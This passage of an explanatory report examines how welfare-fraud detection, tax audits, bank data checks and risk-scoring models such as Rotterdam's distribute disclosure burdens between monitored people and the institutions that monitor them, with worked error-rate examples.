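# Who bears the cost of transparency in AI monitoring: welfare-fraud detection, surveillance and content moderation

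## What monitoring systems ask people to reveal, and how to count the cost

Institutions use monitoring systems to check large numbers of people against their rules and pick out some for closer attention. Welfare offices use them to find overpaid benefits, tax authorities to find undeclared income, police forces to find suspects, and online platforms to find posts that break their terms. Some of the information these systems need is in records that the institution already holds or can demand from employers and banks. The people being monitored have to provide the rest, often by a deadline. Critics argue that the duty to provide information falls mostly on people with little money or standing, while the institutions explain little about their own methods. Testing that claim requires a way to describe what each side has to reveal and the burden of revealing it.

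In *UC Reviews*, a thread on the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet, Evenson described a client of a centre for unemployed people in Blackpool. The client had received Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, for years without trouble. Then he got an instruction to upload identity documents and four months of bank statements. The only explanation was "we are reviewing your claim". Evenson had to ask other advisers whether this was a random check or whether the client should worry.

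The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, makes such requests on a large scale under Targeted Case Review, a programme it began in 2022 to find incorrect payments in existing claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. DWP selects a claim automatically, using simple rules or random selection. An agent looks it over and posts a request for evidence in the claimant's online journal. The claimant has two weeks to respond, and DWP may suspend payment if they miss the deadline. The agent then questions the claimant by telephone and closes the review, arranges a correction up or down, or refers the case to fraud investigators. Agents can send reminders, phone first if they are concerned about someone's welfare, or pause the review of a person in hospital. DWP had completed 1,149,940 reviews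 by the end of March 2025, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

### Legibility and the two directions of disclosure

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word *legibility* for how far an institution can read a person's life through records, identifiers and categories. In his mostly historical examples, states introduced family names, censuses and standard units of measurement, which let distant officials deal with people whose affairs only their neighbours had understood. This simplification makes administration cheaper but discards detail. Similarly, a £300 deposit looks the same on a bank statement whether it is wages, a loan from a sister or a lodger's rent, so the account holder has to explain which it is.

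LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of the system Peruvian officials use to assess household poverty and decide who may receive social support. Officials must turn a family's circumstances into data before they can classify the family.

Information can flow in both directions, so this report uses two terms. *Disclosure by the monitored* is what people under monitoring must reveal or prove about themselves. *Disclosure by the operator* is what the body running a system must reveal about its rules, data, errors and decisions. In the Blackpool case, the operator received four months of a man's transactions and disclosed five words in return.

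Members of Parliament can get fuller answers from DWP, though not always what they ask for. DWP has a new power to require banks to help check whether claimants are eligible. In October 2026 the MP Andrew Snowden asked when it had issued the first notice, to which institution, and for which benefits. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits: Bank Services* (2026), confirmed that it had issued a notice and named the three benefits that the power covers. It withheld the date and the institution because it said operational details could help fraudsters adapt and might harm the commercial interests of the few institutions involved. In *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, written for the Child Poverty Action Group early in the programme, Owen Stevens could say only tentatively that DWP acknowledged some automated decision-making in it, because the department had redacted so much of its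 data protection assessment.

DWP publishes counts of its reviews, and in July 2025 it released its first detailed fairness analysis of one of its machine learning models, which the National Audit Office considered an improvement. It would not make sense to require DWP to reveal as much about its systems as claimants reveal about themselves, because a claimant's bank statements go to one office, while a published detection rule reaches everyone, including people who want to evade it.

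### Three kinds of cost

The client in Blackpool faced an *administrative burden*, which is the time, effort, money and stress of learning about, complying with and enduring an official procedure. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided this burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs in *Administrative Burden*.

Learning costs are the work of finding out what a programme offers, who qualifies and what the office requires. The client did some of this work by going to an adviser, and the adviser did more by asking around. Compliance costs come from meeting the requirements, which in a Targeted Case Review means finding and uploading documents and then attending an interview. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the sense of losing control over one's affairs. Moynihan and colleagues point out that benefit procedures can require evidence about a person's behaviour that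 officials normally demand only from suspected lawbreakers.

Psychological harm is the hardest burden to measure and can be the largest. Disability News Service, in *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), described a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whom it calls Jane. DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 ran until the following July, and the distress it caused led to a suicide attempt. DWP opened another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and launched yet another in November. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP cannot resolve, has upheld two of hers.

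After the first review, DWP told Jane to repay nearly £2,000, so the check was not simply groundless. The review had examined income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat, and the examiner found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges. This is also a single case, and a severe one, and systematic evidence remains thin. The first empirical study of these reviews, by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, draws on 22 interviews with claimants. Those interviews are enough to raise questions about fair process, as the study does, but too few to establish how much a typical review burdens claimants.

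Moynihan and colleagues expect many burdens to serve legitimate purposes, and making sure public money goes to the people entitled to it is plainly one. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimate that it overpaid £9.7 billion in 2025-26, or 6.0% of benefit spending outside the State Pension. DWP suspected fraud in £6.8 billion of that.

But burdens also keep out people who qualify. Moynihan and colleagues collected American estimates showing that nearly everyone eligible for Social Security pensions or Medicare received them, compared with about two-thirds for food stamps and 50% to 70% for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They attribute the gap mainly to the extra work of separating eligible from ineligible people in programmes with an income test. The figures are old, and they don't separate the effect of paperwork from that of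 stigma or of never having heard of the programme.

### When being legible helps

Records used to check claimants can also reduce the paperwork they face. The US tax authority writes to people who appear to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and Moynihan and colleagues cite research in which these reminders raised take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first. The authority can only write to people it can identify. With automatic enrolment, an office that already knows a household's income and composition can start paying without an application, which removes most of the work of learning about the benefit and proving eligibility. Moynihan and colleagues' evidence on defaults comes from private savings plans, where making participation the default had a large effect on participation rates. Benefits have more complicated conditions than savings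 plans, so the effect may not carry over in full.

In Britain, benefit claimants lose money when they disclose too little. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* estimates each year how much more they could receive if they reported their circumstances accurately. The figure for 2025-26 was £3.7 billion. Claimants are not legally entitled to that money until they tell DWP about a change in their circumstances or prove it.

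Claimants sometimes have to disclose information that DWP already has. DWP estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because of a failure to consider claimants' income from other benefits. It classes some of these overpayments as the claimant's error even though its own records contain the income. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018-19 and thinks DWP should count them as its own mistakes.

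### A formula for the honest person's cost

Take someone who follows all the rules. The cost of a monitoring system to that person over a year, on average, is roughly:

**expected yearly cost = chance of being in scope × [routine cost + chance of a false flag × (cost of answering it + loss while payment is stopped)]**

A person is *in scope* if the system covers them. The *routine cost* is the ordinary reporting that everyone in scope must do. The system *flags* a person or case when it selects them for investigation or action, and the flag is false if the person did nothing wrong.

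Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claimant is certain to be covered by the monitoring system and spends 12 hours a year on routine reporting. The claimant also has a 10% chance each year of being falsely flagged. Answering a flag takes 20 hours, and payments continue in the meantime. The expected time spent is 12 + 0.10 × 20 = 14 hours a year.

The average in this example is 14 hours, but nine honest people in ten spend 12 hours and the tenth spends 32, so a modest average can hide a heavy burden on a few. Most of the average comes from routine reporting, so a shorter form might help these people more than a more accurate flagging system would. Because the chance of being in scope multiplies everything else, a person whom the system never covers has no burden, however heavy the burden on others.

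The loss while payment is stopped varies widely. DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit. It found that the model's checks delayed payment by a median of one day. Stevens's *Risky business* quotes the MP Kate Osamor, who told Parliament in January 2022 that 29 constituents had had their payments suspended, in the worst case for 11 months. Adding such a loss to hours of paperwork means converting both into a common unit, and any conversion will understate the harm to a household with no savings. The formula also leaves out distress, unless someone puts a figure on it, and it allows for only one flag a year, although Jane's reviews were less than a year apart.

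Operators leave claimants' time out of their own accounts. Over the three years to March 2025, DWP spent around £358 million on Targeted Case Review and credited it with £581 million of savings. That spending figure excludes claimants' time, as does DWP's measure of how many cases each agent completes in a day.

### Four outcomes and three error rates

The chance of a false flag is one of several easily confused error rates that people quote about these systems. Any system that flags some people and not others produces four outcomes, which the table illustrates with invented figures for 1,000 people.

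| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Did nothing wrong | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that really has the property the system looks for, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The three error measures all start from the same 95 wrongly flagged people and divide by different totals:

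- The *false positive rate* is the share flagged among people who did nothing wrong: 95 of 950, or 10%. This is the "chance of a false flag" in the formula.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share who did nothing wrong among people flagged: 95 of 135, or about 70%.
- The *false positive share* is wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group: 95 of 1,000, or 9.5%.

So an official who says that the system flags only one honest person in ten, and a critic who says that seven in ten of the people it flags are innocent, can both be right. The two figures differ because of the base rate, the share of people who broke the rules. If 200 of the 1,000 had broken the rules, and the system still caught four in five of them and flagged a tenth of the rest, the false discovery rate would drop to a third, but an honest person's risk of being flagged would stay the same.

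Targeted Case Review gives a rough real-world figure for the false discovery rate. DWP found something incorrect in 243,600 of its 1,149,940 reviews, or 21%. In the other 79%, the claimant went through the process and the agent found nothing to correct. This 79% only approximates a false discovery rate, partly because DWP chose some of the cases at random. "Incorrect" also covers honest mistakes and underpayments as well as fraud, so the share of reviewed claimants who were not committing fraud must be higher than 79%. Calculating the false positive rate would require a count of all the correct claims in the caseload, including those DWP never reviewed.

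A random sample is the usual way to estimate a base rate, and by that measure DWP's targeted reviews appear to have done worse than chance. In 2024-25 the reviews found 20% of claims incorrect, while the random sample for DWP's annual statistics found 24%. DWP says the two figures are hard to compare because the sample includes any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. Its equality analysis of October 2024 put the gain from targeting at around 12 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024-25 figures, and settling the matter would require counting errors above the same threshold in both groups.

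### From simple rules to machine learning

This arithmetic does not depend on how a system produces its flags. The systems range from sums that a clerk could do on paper to models that learn patterns from past cases, and DWP alone uses most of these methods. Its reviews have relied on simple rules and random selection. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model for advances, with a caseworker making the final decision. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

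A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for groups protected by equality law. DWP answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no referral figures. The answer is compatible with the news report because a review is not yet a fraud investigation, but a claimant under review may still have to find bank statements.

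Better technology can reduce the number of needless checks. DWP found its advances model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. But the harm also depends on what officials do with a flag, and at that stage crude methods can do as much damage as advanced ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averaging people's incomes, while the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk-scoring model. In a Targeted Case Review, claimants face the same two-week deadline and threat of suspension whether DWP picked them at random or because they matched a rule.

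## Who is monitored: benefit claimants, taxpayers and company owners

Legislators and ministers mostly decide whom an office will monitor, before a caseworker or a model picks out a case. Their choice can matter more than any later improvement in accuracy. Benefit fraud and tax evasion are useful to compare because both cost the government money, and in Britain a separate department handles each and publishes estimates of the losses.

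### Losses, staff and prosecutions in Britain

Each year HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, estimates the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax that people and companies owe and what they pay. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) estimates the gap at £59.2 billion. The nearest equivalent for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is the £9.9 billion it overpaid in 2025-26 across all benefits, including the State Pension, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

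Both totals include mistakes as well as dishonesty. HMRC attributes 35% of the tax gap to people failing to take reasonable care, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, uses a wider definition of tax crime that groups evasion with criminal attacks on the tax system and the hidden economy, which together make up 26% of the gap. Tax crime therefore costs about £7.1 billion if only evasion is counted, or £15.4 billion on the wider definition, compared with £6.8 billion for benefit fraud.

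| | Benefits (DWP) | Tax (HMRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss from all causes | £9.9bn (3.2% of spending) | £59.2bn (6.4% of tax due) |
| Loss put down to fraud or crime | £6.8bn (2.2%) | £7.1bn (0.8%) or £15.4bn (1.7%) |
| Extra enforcement staff planned | up to 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Prosecutions in 2025-26 | more than 600 | 300 |

*The losses are for 2025-26 (benefits) and 2024-25 (tax).*

DWP and HMRC define fraud differently. DWP records an overpayment as fraud when the claimant could reasonably be expected to know the rule and there is evidence, or merely suspicion, of fraudulent intent. HMRC's *Fraud Investigation Service* (2025) limits the term to deliberate omission, concealment or deception. HMRC can therefore count the lost tax as carelessness when a self-employed plumber forgets to declare a job, but if a benefit claimant forgets to declare the same job, the category depends on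 what the reviewer suspects. The tax figures are also less certain, because DWP checks a sample of claims, while HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) divides the tax gap by behaviour using management information, assumptions and expert judgement.

Campaigners have often quoted a much larger disparity. TaxWatch, a research group that investigates tax avoidance and evasion, calculated in *Equality before the law?* (2021) that tax fraud cost nine times as much as benefit fraud in 2018-19, when the estimate for benefit fraud was £2.2 billion. On current figures the ratio is a little over two to one at most, and on the narrow definition the two losses are about equal. Benefit fraud is now the larger problem as a share of the money each department handles.

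Prosecutions have converged too. TaxWatch (2021) counted 85,745 prosecutions for benefit crimes over 11 years and 3,665 for tax crimes, a ratio of 23 to one. In 2025-26 DWP launched more than 600, according to Dunton (2026), in *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties*, while HMRC brought 300. The gap closed because DWP stopped prosecuting on its former scale. HMRC hasn't become tougher: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) found that its fraud service brought 887 prosecutions in 2016-17 and 240 in 2022-23. (The first of those figures is far above TaxWatch's yearly average for tax crime, so the two organisations must be counting different things.)

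For each £1 billion lost to fraud, there are about 88 benefit prosecutions and between 19 and 42 tax prosecutions. This comparison may make tax enforcement look more lenient than it is, because a single tax case can involve far more money. HMRC describes a £20 million VAT fraud that led to 20 convictions, or £1 million for each person convicted. Benefit fraud of £1 million would involve a great many claimants, so prosecutions per pound lost are a poor measure of an individual offender's risk of prosecution.

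Prosecution is a small part of what either department does. HMRC usually relies on civil powers, with penalties of up to 200% of the tax. DWP can offer a suspected fraudster an administrative penalty of half the overpayment, between £350 and £5,000, as an alternative to prosecution. It should offer this only when it has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. Dunton reported that DWP had since cancelled 197 of the 839 penalties that claimants accepted in 2023-24 and 2024-25, or nearly one in four, some because of procedural errors and some because the evidence was too weak. These claimants still had to repay the overpayments, so DWP had not necessarily accused them falsely, but it should not have offered them the penalties.

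The difference in staffing has persisted more than the difference in prosecutions. In 2021 TaxWatch calculated that DWP had 3.5 times as many compliance staff as HMRC, relative to the losses each was chasing. The ratio is almost the same in recent hiring plans. DWP told the UK Parliament in October 2026 that it was funding up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, or about 300 for each £1 billion it overpays. HMRC's planned 5,500 come to about 93 for each £1 billion of the tax gap. According to the National Audit Office, £6.7 billion has been earmarked for fraud and error work at DWP between 2020-21 and 2028-29.

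This is hard to justify by its returns. HMRC reports £22 of tax for every £1 it spends on compliance, and £95 for its work on the largest businesses. Much of the reported tax is an estimate of losses prevented. TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?* (2026) puts the cash HMRC expects to collect at only £12.1 billion of the £50.2 billion it claims, which would lower the return to about £5. DWP's Targeted Case Review saved about £1.60 for every £1 spent over its first three years. Average returns don't show what one more official would bring in, but the difference is large enough that a government interested only in money would probably hire more tax inspectors first.

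Benefit claimants are not unusual in getting things wrong. DWP found 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims incorrect in 2025-26. ICAEW reports that HMRC believes 55% of small companies may be submitting incorrect returns, and that in 34% the mistake costs more than £1,000 in tax. These figures are rough, because HMRC's latest estimate for small businesses rests on just 337 returns, according to TaxWatch. Yet HMRC carried out 306,000 compliance checks on taxpayers of every kind in 2025-26, while DWP's reviews of one benefit averaged about 380,000 a year up to March 2025.

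Officials' mistakes get less attention than either. Dunton (2026) reports in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, pressed DWP in February 2026 to look beyond claimants' behaviour. Official error accounts for overpayments worth 0.4% of benefit spending and for £1.2 billion in underpayments.

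### How the bank-account checks work

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 widened what DWP can see. DWP already receives employees' earnings from HMRC, but it has no quick way to find out how much a claimant has saved or how long they have spent abroad. Banks often know both. The Act lets DWP send a bank an *eligibility verification notice*, and DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) sets out the procedure:

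1. DWP decides what to search for. The notice gives *eligibility indicators*, such as savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. A senior civil servant has to approve it after DWP has recorded why the search is necessary and proportionate. The notice names nobody, because the law forbids DWP to give banks personal data for this purpose.
2. The bank searches its own records for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, and for other personal accounts with the same holder. It tests them, singly or together, against the indicators.
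3. For accounts that match, the bank sends DWP the holder's name and date of birth, the account details and the way in which the account matched. It must not send transactions, or sensitive data such as the holder's ethnicity.
4. DWP compares the names with its list of claimants. It sets aside people who merely receive the money, such as a landlord or someone managing a relative's benefits.
5. Staff look at what else DWP holds. The claimant may have declared the savings already, or the money may be a compensation payment that the benefit rules ignore. If doubts remain, DWP aims to attempt contact within about a month.
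6. Staff then correct the claim, refer it for investigation or leave it alone.

A notice can require one search or repeated searches for up to a year. DWP is starting with a few institutions before extending the scheme.

For most claimants, the scheme is less demanding than a Targeted Case Review. Someone with £300 in the bank doesn't have to find a statement, and DWP doesn't learn what they spent or where. The scheme covers nearly everyone who receives any of three benefits, but places almost no routine burden on them. The burden falls on people whose accounts match the scheme's criteria for an innocent reason. Their number is unknown, and DWP lists reducing false positives among the aims of its trial period.

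Sullivan's *Benefits and banks*, written for the Child Poverty Action Group, explains how such matches could arise. A claimant may hold money in trust for someone else. Wages and benefits don't count as savings until the period they cover has ended, although a bank balance includes them immediately. The code mentions neither case. The government doesn't intend to publish the indicators, and banks may interpret them differently, so a person's chance of being flagged could depend on where they bank. Claimants may never find out about a match that led to nothing, because DWP doesn't tell account holders each time a bank sends it their details.

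The search also covers people who don't claim benefits. When a benefit is paid into a joint account, the bank may send details of every account that either holder has there, because it can't tell which of them is the claimant. DWP promises to destroy irrelevant data, but by then it has already received details of the other holder's savings.

Banks have better protection against the notices than claimants have against the suspension of their payments. A bank can ask DWP for a review within 14 days or appeal to a tribunal, and normally needn't comply while it waits. A bank that fails to comply without a good reason faces an initial penalty of up to £1,000, then up to £40 a day, which a tribunal can increase. A claimant can appeal against a decision on entitlement, but not against the suspension of payments while DWP decides. Sullivan explains that the claimant can only plead hardship or seek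 judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of the decision. An independent reviewer will report on the notices every year, but the reviewer's remit doesn't cover the ordinary DWP procedures that follow a match, under which payments are stopped.

HMRC, like DWP, collects financial data in bulk. In 2025-26 it received information on more than 11 million financial accounts from 104 jurisdictions under an international agreement on offshore accounts. It compares this information with people's tax returns. Since January 2026 British cryptoasset firms have also had to collect information on their users for HMRC. The state can therefore see the savings of a person with £200,000 in Jersey in much the same way as those of a Universal Credit claimant with £17,000 in Leeds, even if neither has done anything suspicious. HMRC attributes £1.13 billion of extra tax since 2016-17 to the offshore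 data, a small amount compared with the tax gap.

### Tax audits in the United States

American researchers have studied who is audited in more detail, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has given some of them access to individual tax returns. Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Because such estimates contain errors, they used two methods designed to give lower and upper bounds on the true disparity, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

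Most of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, where Black claimants were more likely to be audited than others. The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing which of these returns to audit. Black claimants faced higher audit rates when the simulation selected the returns most likely to contain some error, or focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, but not when it selected the returns with the most unpaid tax.

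The IRS calls an audit that finds nothing a "no-change" audit. The share of audits that end this way is a false discovery rate, and keeping it low means fewer people are audited needlessly. But a model that minimises it selects returns with small, certain mistakes, which are common on simple returns where eligibility for the earned income tax credit depends on where a child lived. The IRS told Congress in 2023 that its own initial work supported the finding that Black taxpayers were audited at higher rates, and it later announced a large cut in audits focused on the credit.

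Which income groups are audited also depends on what the model is built to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2022) compared models that predict *whether* a return understates the tax owed with models that predict *by how much*. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of hiding $500 in tax and another has a 30% chance of hiding $20,000. A model that predicts whether tax is understated picks the $500 return, while one that predicts the amount picks the $20,000 return, because its expected value is $6,000 rather than $450. In the paper's experiments, more flexible models of the first kind moved audits from high earners to people on middle incomes. Predicting amounts moved audits back towards high earners and raised more revenue.

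Audits of the rich cost more because their affairs are complicated and they can afford advisers. Black and colleagues warned that an agency focused narrowly on its return on spending could go back to cheap audits of poorer people. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and Stuart, 2023) found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes produced more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Most of that money came from people who paid more tax in the years after an audit. The immediate return was also higher at the top, at about $6 per dollar for the richest 0.1% against an average of about $2. The cost of these audits is therefore a weak reason for avoiding them, provided the agency has staff who can carry them out.

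The IRS audits the very rich more often than other people. In 2024 it reported an audit rate of 11% for individuals with incomes above $10 million for the 2019 tax year, and planned to raise it to 16.5% for 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the average for all individuals at 0.25% for 2019. These figures are evidence against the claim that the IRS leaves millionaires alone and pursues only the poor. But they don't separate out the large group in between, whose employers report their wages and who claim no tax credit for the low-paid. The IRS seldom audits people in this group.

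The plan to audit more of the rich needed more staff. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the IRS, counted about 103,000 IRS employees in January 2025 and 77,000 in May, with heavy losses among the revenue agents who handle complicated returns. With fewer of these agents, the IRS can still send automated letters asking people on low incomes to prove where their children live.

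### Records that richer families do not create

Sometimes the available data lead to closer monitoring of poor people, even though nobody decided to target them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide whether to investigate. The score predicts whether the county will later remove the child from home. The county calculates it from its own records, which have included child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment.

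The political scientist Virginia Eubanks found in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that a quarter of the variables in the tool's original version measured the use of programmes for people on low incomes, such as food stamps. Getting addiction treatment through the county adds to a mother's file, but paying for a private clinic, therapist or nanny doesn't. Because the county can calculate risk only from the records it holds, it may rate two mothers differently even when they pose the same risk to their children.

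The tool runs only after a call, so it doesn't decide who is reported. Staff can also disagree with the score, and records of earlier harm to a child may be useful when a caller gives few details. These are reasons to use the existing data, but they don't fill the gaps in it. Leaving out benefit records would remove the most direct measures of poverty, but jail and public clinic records would still contain more information about poor families. Buying private clinic data would make the treatment more equal by extending surveillance to everyone, which hardly anyone proposes.

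### Company owners

A company can hold property or bank accounts without revealing who controls it, which makes companies useful to people hiding money from tax authorities, creditors or the police. Registers of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company, are meant to prevent this. In 2018 the European Union required its member states to open these registers to the public.

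In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement that member states let anyone look up a company's owners. A company and a business owner had brought the case against Luxembourg's register, and the owner argued that publicity exposed the family to crimes such as kidnapping. The court held that public access interfered seriously with the rights to private life and data protection, and that the fight against money laundering didn't justify opening the information to everyone. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days. The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, and the EU gave them access in a 2024 directive.

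After the ruling, company owners must still identify themselves to the authorities. This puts them closer than the public register did to the position of a claimant who uploads four months of bank statements, which DWP doesn't publish. The ruling therefore doesn't show that European law protects owners' privacy and ignores that of the poor. Britain, outside the EU, still publishes the names of people with significant control of companies.

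The American change went further. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to give the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, their owners' names, dates of birth, addresses and identity documents, for a database that was closed to the public. The bureau had expected the rule to cover about 32 million companies. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The government said the exemption relieved small businesses of an unnecessary burden. The paperwork seems no heavier than an application for food stamps, which asks for the household's income and expenses as well as its identity, and which people have to renew.

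### Scrutiny at the top

Some powerful people and companies face closer checks than any benefit claimant. HMRC assigns a dedicated compliance manager to each of about 2,000 of the largest British businesses and is investigating around half of the largest at any one time, a higher review rate than for any benefit. However, a large company has a tax department to handle these checks, whose wages it can deduct as a business expense, and a named official to call. HMRC also prosecutes few wealthy individuals for tax fraud, with 25 prosecuted in the year to March 2024, up from five two years earlier, according to Lexology's *HMRC expands fraud investigation team, targets more individual prosecutions*.

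Politicians are a clearer exception. British banks must carry out extra checks on *politically exposed persons*, people in prominent public positions such as ministers, MPs and senior judges, because they have more opportunity to take bribes. The checks also cover their close relatives and associates. A bank can ask where a minister's wealth came from, and can question the minister's adult daughter even if she has never held office. MPs must also publish their outside earnings, gifts and larger shareholdings, and senior American officials file public reports of their assets and debts. Anyone can read these disclosures, so in this respect both groups disclose more than claimants do.

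These duties follow from holding power, and most people accept them for that reason. They show that legislators will subject influential people to scrutiny when the risk is specific enough. The duties end, or at least ease, when someone leaves office. People can also avoid them by not standing for Parliament, whereas a claimant who refuses to show DWP their bank statements can lose the money they live on.

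### Should claimants have to disclose more?

The best argument for asking more of claimants is that the state can't pay according to need without knowing who is in need. DWP pays the State Pension regardless of savings, so it has no reason to ask pensioners about them for that purpose. It overpaid only 0.2% of State Pension spending in 2025-26. Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings and whether the claimant lives with a partner, and its overpayment rate was 8.5%. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings accounted for more than £6 in every £10 of Universal Credit fraud. Employers can report wages, and banks can now report savings, but no database reliably shows whether two people are living as a couple, so someone has to ask.

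Defenders of these checks also point out that benefit money comes from other people, many of them not well off, who are entitled to know that it goes where Parliament intended. Checks can protect claimants too, since an error that DWP finds after one month creates a much smaller debt than one it finds after three years. The prospect of a check may also deter fraud.

These arguments support asking claimants about their circumstances, but they give much less support to how governments divide their attention between claimants and taxpayers. Uncollected tax is also public money, and a self-employed person's profits are as hard to see from outside as a claimant's living arrangements. Audits also deter taxpayers from underpaying. Boning and colleagues found that this deterrent effect, relative to the money an audit raised immediately, was fairly consistent across income groups. A government could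 accept every argument for checking claimants and still conclude that it should move staff from DWP to HMRC.

In *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017), the American law professor Khiara Bridges describes how pregnant women seeking care through Medicaid had to answer questions about their diet, relationships, finances and past experience of violence, many of which had no bearing on whether they qualified. Women with private insurance could keep such matters to themselves. Bridges rejects need as the explanation for these questions. She argues that the state assumes poor people are poor because of bad character, and therefore treats poor mothers as a risk to their children. A public health official could answer that some of the questions identify women who need help, and that good private doctors ask them too. But a private patient can usually refuse to answer or change doctors without losing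 her care.

Eubanks calls the modern system a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions where nineteenth-century American counties housed people who asked for relief. Poorhouses were so unpleasant that many people stayed away, but they were also expensive to run, which limited how many people they could hold. Eubanks objects that a database has no such limit and can keep a record of someone's worst year long after they have recovered. The British bank checks partly support her argument, since no department could have afforded to inspect millions of accounts by hand. They also show that cheaper scrutiny can be less intrusive when it replaces a demand for four months of transactions with one question about a balance.

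*Overseers of the Poor* (2001), by the political scientist John Gilliom, draws on interviews with about 50 mothers receiving welfare in Appalachian Ohio, where the state had introduced a computer system that compared their claims with other records. The mothers complained about fear, humiliation and the difficulty of feeding children on what they received, but seldom mentioned a right to privacy. Many had earned a little undeclared money by babysitting or cleaning houses. This was fraud under the rules, and the state was right that closer monitoring would find more of it. The mothers said that nobody could live on the benefit without breaking the rules. Better monitoring could not have resolved that complaint, because it was about the level of payment.

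## How a welfare-fraud model scores people

A government that monitors benefit claimants has to choose which of them to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help make that choice. The city has since abandoned the model, but it is still the best-documented example of its kind because journalists obtained the working model as well as papers about it.

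Rotterdam pays social assistance to about 30,000 people. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over development in 2018. The model gave each recipient a *risk score*, a number from 0 to 1 meant to show how likely they were to be receiving money unlawfully. Staff ranked everyone by score and called in people near the top for what the city called a re-examination.

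Dutch councils had scored claimants long before Rotterdam's model. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades. Its risk indicators included driving a taxi and living in a low-income neighbourhood. Rotterdam's model drew its patterns from data, whereas nobody outside the system ever validated the spreadsheet's calculations.

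### What the city fed into the model

The model used 315 variables, detailed in Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. They included age, gender, neighbourhood and the number of days someone had lived at their address. About 20 concerned language, including how well a person spoke Dutch and whether they had met the language requirement for benefits. Others recorded how often someone had emailed the city and how long their last relationship had lasted.

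Another 54 variables came from caseworkers' own judgements, including comments on people's appearance. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, the city converted any comment to a 1 and an empty field to a 0, so a note praising someone's motivation had the same effect as one complaining about it. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score.

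The data came from two city systems, one for paying benefits and one for helping people back to work. If a recipient told a job adviser that psychological problems kept them from working, the fraud model could use that information in scoring them.

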